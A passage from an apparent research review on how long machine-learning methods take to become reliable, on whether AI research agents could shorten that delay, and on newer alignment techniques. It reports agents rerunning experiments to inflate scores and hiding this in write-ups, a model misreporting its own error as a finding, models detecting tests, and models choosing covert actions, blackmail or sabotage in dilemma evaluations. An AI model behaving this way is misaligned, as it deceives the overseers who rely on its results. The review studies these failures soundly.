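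Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, from 1958. For machine learning methods, it estimates the share that are still unreliable after time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every finishing time up to t

Here n is the number of methods that have not yet finished just before a given finishing time, and d is the number that finish at that time. A censored case counts in n only until observation of it ends.

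The calculation needs one date per method. A moderate definition of reliability might require a recipe that covers the method's main uses and has been widely used by outsiders. StyleGAN2 meets this definition for GANs, as do DPO for RLHF training and the pre-norm design for small transformers. DreamerV3 doesn't meet it because its main results come from games and simulated robots, and ScaleRL doesn't because it leaves out tool use.

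| Time since first paper | Event | Methods still waiting just before | Factor | Share still unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yr | Batch normalization finishes | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 2 yr 8 mo | Transformers finish | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 2 yr 10 mo | Observation of reasoning models ends | 4 | – | 67% |
| 5 yr 6 mo | GANs finish | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 6 yr 6 mo | RLHF training finishes | 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
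| 13 yr | Observation of deep reinforcement learning ends | 1 | – | 22% |

The median, the time at which the share falls below 50%, is 5 years 6 months. Without the two unfinished cases, it would have been 4 years 1 month.

The estimate assumes that a censored method is as likely to become reliable later as other methods that were still unreliable at the same age. This is reasonable for reasoning models, which are censored only because they are new, but much less reasonable for a method that researchers abandoned.

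### How the definition changes the median

The moderate definition involves several judgement calls, so the next table compares it with a loose definition and a strict one. The loose definition accepts the earliest plausible recipe. The strict definition adds to the moderate one by requiring that the method work in the largest models, with small batches and on newer tasks, and that trained models behave reliably.

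| Method | Loose | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 1 yr | 1 yr | 3 yr 1 mo |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1 yr 8 mo | 2 yr 10 mo+ | 2 yr 10 mo+ |
| Transformers | 2 yr 8 mo | 2 yr 8 mo | 9 yr 6 mo+ |
| GANs | 5 yr 6 mo | 5 yr 6 mo | 10 yr 7 mo |
| RLHF | 6 yr 6 mo | 6 yr 6 mo | 9 yr 6 mo+ |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 9 yr 1 mo | 13 yr+ | 13 yr+ |
| **Median** | **4 yr 1 mo** | **5 yr 6 mo** | **10 yr 7 mo** |

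The strict median depends almost entirely on R3GAN, the 2025 recipe for GANs. By the time it appeared, only GANs and deep reinforcement learning were still under observation, so this one event cuts the estimated share of methods not yet dependable from 80% to 40%. If further tests show that R3GAN isn't dependable, only batch normalization will have met the strict definition, and there will be no median.

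The moderate median is less fragile. Replacing StyleGAN2's date with R3GAN's, for example, raises it by only a year, to 6 years 6 months.

The starting point matters more. If we count from when a method first did something useful, GANs start with DCGAN in November 2015 and RLHF starts with the summarization work of September 2020. Under the moderate definition, this lowers the median to 3 years 3 months.

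Several of these dates also rely on how widely people used a method, and users may not report its failures. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched 7,075 public discussions about seven software frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning. Only 48 reported a training failure, and 23 of those described a collapse without naming a cause. Many users probably fix a failed run or give up without telling anyone, so a method can look reliable before it is.

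### What six cases can show

Six cases give only a rough idea of the median wait, even if the dates are right. If the cases were independent random draws, each would have an even chance of falling above the true median, and the chance of all six falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. We could then be about 97% confident that the true median lies between the shortest wait and the longest. Under the moderate definition, that range runs from one year to more than thirteen.

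A forecaster can also use the six cases without estimating a median. If a seventh method is exchangeable with them, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests a longer or shorter wait, then every ordering of the seven waits is equally likely. The new method therefore has a one-in-seven chance, about 14%, of taking longer than all the others. Deep reinforcement learning has already taken 13 years under the moderate definition, so the seventh method has roughly a one-in-seven chance of taking longer than that.

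The six cases are not independent. RLHF originally used PPO, which came from deep reinforcement learning, and GRPO is a revision of PPO. RLHF and GRPO both train transformers, which use a variant of batch normalization, and DCGAN needed batch normalization to get deep generators to learn. A weakness in PPO could therefore have delayed three of the six methods.

The six histories probably count as fewer than six independent cases, though it is hard to say how many. If they count as three, the confidence that the median wait lies between the shortest and longest falls from 97% to 75%, and the chance that a new method takes longer than all of them rises to one in four. All six also come from a period of about ten years, so they provide little evidence of how long methods took before 2013.

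### Methods that researchers dropped

Many methods started with a promising paper and then disappeared, and these are missing from the sample.

Capsule networks are one example. They replace a network's single-number units with small lists of numbers, called capsules, meant to represent objects and their parts. In 2017, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton's version set a record on handwritten digits with fewer parameters than ordinary image networks, and many researchers began working on the idea.

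*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that nobody had made capsule networks work well on large datasets. The best capsule network classified about 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the best networks of other kinds reached about 90%. The researchers tested 121 designs and found that many capsules received almost no gradient and stopped contributing. In one network, only about 6 of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were still active after training. They concluded that capsule networks most likely can't work beyond toy examples.

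The available software may also have held capsule networks back. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) describes a capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of an ordinary image network and a sixteenth of the parameters, but ran much more slowly in the two most common software frameworks and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses capsule networks as an example of an unusual design that is hard to train on specialised chips. Researchers may therefore drop a sound idea because it suits the current tools badly.

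Neural Turing Machines had a similar start. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) connected a network to an external memory and trained it to copy and sort lists from examples. Almost four years later, *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) reported that there was still no stable open-source version. The inventors had not published their code, and in several public versions the gradients sometimes became invalid numbers, which ended training.

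Leaving these two methods out of the moderate estimate biases the median downward. Capsule networks had gone about 5 years 3 months without becoming reliable by January 2023, and Neural Turing Machines 3 years 9 months by July 2018. Counting both as ordinary censored cases raises the median from 5 years 6 months to about 6 years, but this assumes they would have gone on to become reliable as often as the other methods. If neither would ever have become reliable, the median is 6 years 6 months. With six such failures instead of two, the estimated share of methods still unreliable would level off at 65%, so there would be no median.

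Dropped methods probably far outnumber famous ones. Pan identified 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models. Only 37 of these methods had reached any of the seven training frameworks by October 2026, and only one was on by default in every run. GSPO, an improvement to GRPO, reached a framework within three days. In the month it appeared, 43 other papers proposed general methods, and two of those methods reached a framework.

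Most of the methods that the frameworks left out were never properly tested. Pan found no public discussion of 96% of them, and the frameworks' maintainers had turned down or redirected proposals for only 12. Inclusion doesn't prove that a method is reliable either. Still, anyone who studies GSPO because it is well known is studying a very unusual member of its group.

Controlled tests of transformer designs show the same pattern. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found that most published changes to the transformer didn't improve performance when tested in the same codebase, and that few had come into wide use.

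Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared 19 modified designs with a standard one on 12 tests. Only two were clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those diverged at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds.

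Zhao and colleagues used one training recipe for every design, so some of the losing designs might have done better with settings tuned for them. Testing at only one model size can also understate the value of a change. Normalizing the queries and keys improved the average score by only half a percentage point, too little to be statistically significant after the correction, although the same change had stopped an 8-billion-parameter image model from diverging in 2023.

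The six histories can't show how likely a new method is to become dependable. They are better evidence of how long successful methods take to become dependable, although they leave out obscure methods that succeeded slowly.

### Other estimates of the delay

Three other writers have put numbers on similar delays. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) measured how long one researcher took to reproduce published papers. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021) estimated how long the tools for deep learning took to mature. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Brooks (2026), offered rules of thumb for new technologies in general. The estimates range from weeks to decades, largely because they cover different intervals.

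| Source | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | A researcher begins to reproduce a paper | The researcher's own code confirms most of the claims | Median 53.5 days, mean 218.8 days |
| Byrnes | Deep learning's 2012 breakthrough in image recognition | Mature tools and billion-parameter models | About 7 years, or 3 to 6 for a successor |
| Brooks | A new research idea | A solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years |

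Raff's times come from an earlier project, described in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Over six years, Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162. Success meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. The later study recovered start and end dates for 90 of the successes. The mean time is four times the median because some papers took months or years. The longest took four and a half years, on and off.

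Raff measures from when someone starts trying to reproduce a paper, which leaves out part of the wait for an independent reproduction. The first open reproduction of RLHF summaries, for example, came three and a half years after the original, probably because few outsiders had tried earlier. Raff's measurement also ends when the code gives the published results on the published problems, when the method is still far from being a dependable default.

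Raff acknowledges the data's weaknesses. One person did all the work and chose papers partly out of personal interest. The dates come from software records and don't show how many hours each paper took or whether other work interrupted it. The other 72 successes had no recorded times, and the analysis treated each of the 93 failures as having taken at least the average time of the successes. Many of the papers described popular algorithms that other people had already reproduced, which probably made them easier to reproduce again.

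The median of 53.5 days also covers only successful attempts. If none of the failed attempts would ever have worked, the median for all 255 would be about the 79th percentile of the successful times, which is considerably longer. Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one. Large language models usually need one, so the figures may be a poor guide to the methods that matter most today.

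Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only 1 of the other 24. The replies may not explain the whole difference, since researchers whose work is sound and well documented may be more willing to answer. But a gap this large suggests that papers often leave out essential knowledge that only a method's inventors have.

Byrnes's seven years run from AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. During that time, companies released the main software frameworks and specialised chips. Byrnes guesses that a very different kind of learning algorithm would need only three to six years, because much of the money, hardware and expertise would carry over. He admits to limited knowledge of the history, and he adopts the premise about a brain-like algorithm only for the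 sake of argument.

Good tools also don't make every method dependable. Five of the methods in the sample existed by 2019, but under the moderate definition only batch normalization was dependable for most of that year.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates that a new kind of AI would take at most about two years to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. This is much shorter than the earlier estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Byrnes thinks most of the work would come before those two years began. The figure is also a guess based on a theory of intelligence rather than on a record of similar cases.

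The maintainers of scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, use another rule of thumb, which Pan cites. They normally consider an algorithm only if it is at least three years old, has 200 citations and is in wide use. The reinforcement learning frameworks were much less cautious, taking a median of about 30 days to add the methods they included. Even so, only two methods in the sample, batch normalization and transformers, had a dependable default within three years under the moderate definition.

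Brooks gives the longest estimate, but the period it measures ends with a convincing demonstration, which is roughly where most of the six histories begin. The essay supports the estimate with one example, neural networks. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and neural networks took over image labelling only in 2012. Brooks doesn't say how many ideas the estimate is based on, and ideas that never reached a demonstration are easy to forget, so the estimate may have the same selection bias.

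Still, the essay is a useful reminder that a long period of work can precede a method's first paper. Deep reinforcement learning has gone more than thirty years without a dependable default, counting from the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

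## Could more researchers, or AI researchers, shorten the delay?

More researchers could probably have shortened most of the six delays, because important work often went undone for years after it became possible. But some faults showed up only after others were fixed, so even an unlimited number of researchers would have had to wait for some results. AI researchers might also speed up the steps that must happen in order, though as of late 2026 they are much better at improving a score than at judging what a result means.

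### What caused the delays

Seven causes recur in the histories.

| Cause | Example | Would more people or computers have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| One fault hides another | OpenAI had to train a model on labelers' choices to see that they rewarded copied sentences | Little |
| A fault appears only at larger scale | Attention logits made an image transformer diverge at about 8 billion parameters | Little, unless a small model can reproduce the fault |
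| A training run takes a long time | Google's PaLM took about two months | Up to a point |
| Nobody does the work | The formula behind DPO was public for 3 years 8 months before anyone trained a model with it directly | Yes |
| Experiments cost too much | Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of processor time | Yes |
| There is no good measure | GAN researchers had to look at the pictures to judge a run | Partly |
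| Inventors leave out details | The PPO paper barely described nine details of OpenAI's code | Yes, but a fuller paper would have been cheaper |

Hidden faults, scale and long training runs account for most of the serial time. The other causes mostly add waiting time, though the two categories overlap. Many teams can study a large-model failure at once if a small model reproduces it, but somebody usually has to meet the failure at full size first. Developing good measures also takes some serial time, because people rarely write a test for a failure they haven't yet seen, although OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update for flattery before release.

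RLHF is the case where the serial part of the delay is easiest to separate from the rest. RLHF training took 78 months to become dependable, and for 44 of those months the formula behind DPO was available in Ziegler's 2019 paper. If somebody had derived DPO from it immediately, the wait would have been about 34 months, so at most 44% of the delay was serial. This estimate relies on hindsight, because the derivation was a short piece of algebra but nobody knew it was there to find. Extra researchers might have spent those years improving PPO instead.

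### Dividing the work

A simple formula shows how much a larger workforce can help:

T = S + P/n

Here T is the total time, S is the serial time, P is the time the original workforce took to do the rest of the work, and n is how many times larger the workforce becomes. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law when they apply it to programs running on several processors.

Suppose a method took four years to become reliable, and 40% of that time was serial. Then S is 1.6 years and P is 2.4 years. With ten times the parallel effort, the method would take 1.6 + 0.24 years, or about 1.8. The next table shows the result for other serial shares.

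| Serial share of the four years | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| 40% | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 70% | 3.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.8 years |

In the 40% case, doubling the workforce saves more than a year, but increasing it from ten times its original size to a hundred times saves less than three months. No workforce, however large, can finish more than 2.5 times as fast as the original.

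Real teams will do worse than this, because new people need training and often repeat each other's work. The formula also includes only work on making the method reliable, and most papers that cite a popular method, such as GANs, probably don't contribute to that.

### Shortening each round

The serial time isn't fixed either. Much of it consists of rounds of debugging, in which a team trains a model, finds out what went wrong and designs the next attempt. With k rounds of length r,

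S = k × r

In the example, eight rounds of 2.4 months each make up the 1.6 years (19.2 months) of serial time. The next table keeps the eight rounds and the tenfold parallel effort but shortens each round.

| Length of a round | Serial time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 19.2 months | 22.1 months |
| 1.2 months | 9.6 months | 12.5 months |
| 0.6 months | 4.8 months | 7.7 months |

Halving the length of a round saves 9.6 months, far more than another tenfold increase in the workforce would.

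How much a round can be shortened depends on how its time is divided. Suppose the 2.4 months consist of one month of training, one month of diagnosis and 0.4 months of design. If diagnosis and design become ten times as fast, the round still takes 1.14 months, because training is no faster. Shortening the training requires faster hardware or a smaller test. For example, Wen and colleagues ran a single-machine version of an eight-machine fault in three minutes.

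Extra people can also reduce the number of rounds by trying several repairs at once. Suppose the eight rounds come from four faults, and each repair has a 50% chance of working, so each fault takes two rounds on average. If five teams try independent repairs in the same round, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. The four faults then take about 4.1 rounds in total. More teams can't bring this below four if each fault stays hidden until the previous one is fixed.

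The teams also need to test their fixes separately. Arcee Trinity's engineers were short of time and put six changes into one run, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

GANs give a rough idea of how long real rounds last. DCGAN, the Wasserstein loss, the gradient penalty, spectral normalization, BigGAN and StyleGAN2 make six rounds in five and a half years, an average of 11 months each. Some of these repairs didn't depend on the one before, so the chain of repairs that had to happen in order may be shorter. Training one of these networks usually took days or weeks, so most of each round was spent on other work, such as coming up with the idea and comparing it with competing methods. A faster pace was possible, since the gradient penalty appeared only about two months after Arjovsky and colleagues asked for a replacement for weight clipping. Six rounds at that pace would have taken about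 a year.

### Soares's case for a long serial part

Debugging an existing method may be the easier part of the work. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that alignment also needs new concepts, and that these take much longer to develop.

In Soares's toy model, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four 25-year pieces, and no team can finish any of them sooner. The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years, even if the four pieces are done in parallel.

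Suppose artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) is 26 years away. A project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time, even if it also completes all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that research that makes AI more powerful is justified because it advances alignment even more.

The 25-year figure is illustrative, but Soares bases the general idea on the history of mathematics and physics. Some advances, such as Einstein's general relativity, seem to have needed one person to rethink a subject for years. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing them may take a new generation that has learned the old concepts but isn't attached to them. If alignment needs three such replacements, Soares doubts that even a large and well-funded field could manage them in five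 years. By contrast, many people can share the work of observing how an existing AI system behaves.

In another essay, Soares writes that alignment researchers don't "stack": four times as many skilled people can't finish the work in about a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a strong vision tends to start a separate line of work. Soares thinks assistants and close collaborators might double such a researcher's speed, but reports trying several ways to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, none of which worked. If every line of work takes 30 years, starting more of them doesn't make the first success come sooner.

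Soares concedes that some lines are shorter than others. Suppose their lengths are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50 years. A single line then takes 30 years on average. The shortest of n independent lines that start together takes an average of 10 + 40/(n + 1) years, which is 14 years for nine lines. Researchers who never help each other could therefore halve the wait, as long as people recognise the successful line when it finishes.

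In the comments on the two essays, one reader also objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide among many people, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers can help only once there is a framework.

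Other readers questioned whether anyone can plan around serial work. Researchers may need the results of parallel work to know which work is serial. Alignment may also not need a complete theory if researchers can keep making each generation of AI systems safe enough to help align the next. In support of Soares, one reader wrote that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and knew of no group that had sped this up.

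The six histories fit the engineering view better. None of the repairs required a new generation of researchers, and a short derivation ended the longest avoidable delay in RLHF. But each history begins after somebody had the central idea, so it leaves out the period that worries Soares most. The two decades between TD-Gammon and DQN, when most of the field gave up on combining neural networks with Q-learning, look more like the slow progress Soares describes.

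### Trammell's limit on automated research

Soares was writing about human researchers, who are scarce. If AI systems can do research, a company could run millions of them, and the number of researchers might stop being the main limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress could still be limited by how well research can be split into tasks done in parallel. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

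Extra researchers help only if they can find different things to do and combine the results. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can double its output by doing everything twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one.

Standard economic models of research allow for diminishing returns, but they set no limit on how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

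Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps people or AI systems divide research and recombine it. One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can coordinate. In the formula T = S + P/n, this sets a maximum for n.

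Experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth, which contributes to S. Training takes many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. In practice, spreading a run over more processors also shortens it, up to a point.

Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress rely on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research.

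| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

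Trammell doesn't claim to know which outcome is most likely, but thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. The histories of RLHF and batch normalization support this, because useful work on both went undone for years.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. But copies of one model also have similar blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the rounds model, the equivalent is five teams all trying the same repair, which still gives them only a 50% chance of fixing the fault.

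Nobody has measured these limits well. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of later improvements to be harder. Researchers could then see at what size a group starts mostly repeating its own work, and how much that size increases with better coordination.

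In the longer paper, Trammell also suggests studying the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works without the others, people could have found them all at the same time, but if some help only in combination, people probably had to find them in sequence.

The tests of R3GAN on StackedMNIST show the second pattern, because the advantage of the relativistic loss appeared only after the second penalty stopped training from diverging. A team with enough computers can find such pairs of changes by testing every combination, but even ten possible changes make 1,024 combinations.

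### What AI agents can do now

AI agents are already good at research tasks with a clear score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

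AI models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models may also perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

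Better models save researchers time. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study counted only active human work, so it doesn't show how much calendar time the newer model saved.

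The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

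This is evidence against a low ceiling on AI research today. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. A company's overall progress also comes from many projects running in parallel, so it could double while debugging any one method takes nearly as long as before.

A trial by Epoch AI comes closer to testing how well agents can develop a single method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a better way to train a language model. The target was the improvement achieved by SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

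Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and it achieved 15% when running times were similar. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Human teams have had similar trouble reproducing results independently.

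Both Fable 5 and Sol also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. According to their records, both knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Reporting the luckiest of several runs had already misled people about deep reinforcement learning, and agents can do this much faster than people can.

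Agents can also misinterpret experiments they run honestly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

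### Which delays would remain

AI agents are best suited to shortening delays that occur because nobody has done the work. They can rerun old experiments, search code for undocumented details and repeat a training recipe with a hundred different seeds. An agent could easily have run the noise experiment on batch normalization in 2015 if somebody had asked for it. A current model could also easily do the algebra behind DPO, but a model that tends to reuse existing ideas might not have looked for it.

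Agents don't remove the shortage of computers, and may worsen it by proposing more experiments. The ScaleRL study used more than 400,000 processor-hours, over 130 times as many as each agent had in Epoch's trial. The lack of a measure is also still a problem, because METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful and agents may exploit whatever score they are given to optimize.

Hidden faults still have to appear one after another, but agents could shorten each round. The last table shows the four-year example if agents sped up everything, including the parallel work, except training. The example has eight rounds, each with one month of training.

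| Scenario | Length of a round | Serial time | Parallel work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.4 months | 19.2 months | 28.8 months | 48 months |
| Agents double the speed | 1.7 months | 13.6 months | 14.4 months | 28 months |
| Agents make it ten times as fast | 1.14 months | 9.1 months | 2.9 months | 12 months |
| Ten times as fast, plus half a month of human checking per round | 1.64 months | 13.1 months | 2.9 months | 16 months |

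With the tenfold speed-up and no checking, training takes eight of the 12 months. Agents could shorten training only by finding smaller experiments that show the same faults, which doesn't help with a fault nobody has yet seen at full size. Skipping the human checks would save at most four months, and a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's could lose some of that time, because the team would design its next round around a false result.

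## How have newer alignment techniques fared so far?

Because RLHF still doesn't produce reliable behaviour, researchers have tried many additions and alternatives. Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment, sparse autoencoders, activation steering and debate are among the best tested. Each has had at least one encouraging result, but none is a dependable default yet. Test results have also become harder to trust, because recent models often detect that they are being tested.

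### Training on written principles

In RLHF, the model has to infer the rules from thousands of human choices. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the rules down instead, in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). Their model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. The second stage was ordinary RLHF, except that a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these judgments replaced human labels on harmfulness.

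People who compared the new model with one trained with RLHF found it less harmful at a similar level of helpfulness. But models trained for too long added stock phrases to most replies to harmful requests, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is the same over-optimisation that Gao measured in RLHF.

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried Constitutional AI on an open model with 8 billion parameters. Attacks on the model succeeded 40.8% less often, but its helpfulness score fell by 9.8% and its output showed signs of model collapse. Zhang suspects that small models' own answers are too poor for them to learn from.

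Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for models that reason before they answer. They put the safety rules in the prompt, have a model reason about them, and keep the responses that a second model rates highly. They then delete the rules from the prompt and train on the remaining text, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a judge that can see the rules.

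An outside team soon got a similar approach to work. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained open reasoning models on only 1,000 examples of this kind and report an average improvement of 40% on four safety tests.

The most demanding test came in September 2025, when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models on rules against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly doing a task badly. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

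A thirtyfold reduction in covert actions on unfamiliar tests is one of the best results for any alignment technique. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

### Teaching a model why

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas. In each test, the model had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The obvious approach was to train it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well.

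| Added training data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss the ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the model in the advice data only talked to a user and never had to act. It also gave the best result on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit, so it mostly made the test less useful.

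Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained using revised methods.

The success of the advice data depended on having a model rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of 1%. Another company could easily train on its own "ethical advice" data without such a step and conclude that the technique doesn't work, much as early users of PPO missed details in OpenAI's code.

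Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. They think Claude misbehaved because its earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations and didn't cover tasks with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, they argue, the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a different name.

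Related experiments have had mixed results on how much such documents help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models came to hold different values. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason. On realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored much the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

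In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey was more pessimistic than Kutasov, who works at the same company. Lindsey, whose team studies the internals of Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

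These accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that carried over best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they did most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why the training works. They also don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

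### Sparse autoencoders

If researchers could read a model's internal activations, they might catch bad intentions that never show up in a test. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a particular combination of activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for these directions. It approximates a list of activations x as

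x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is (never below zero). Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

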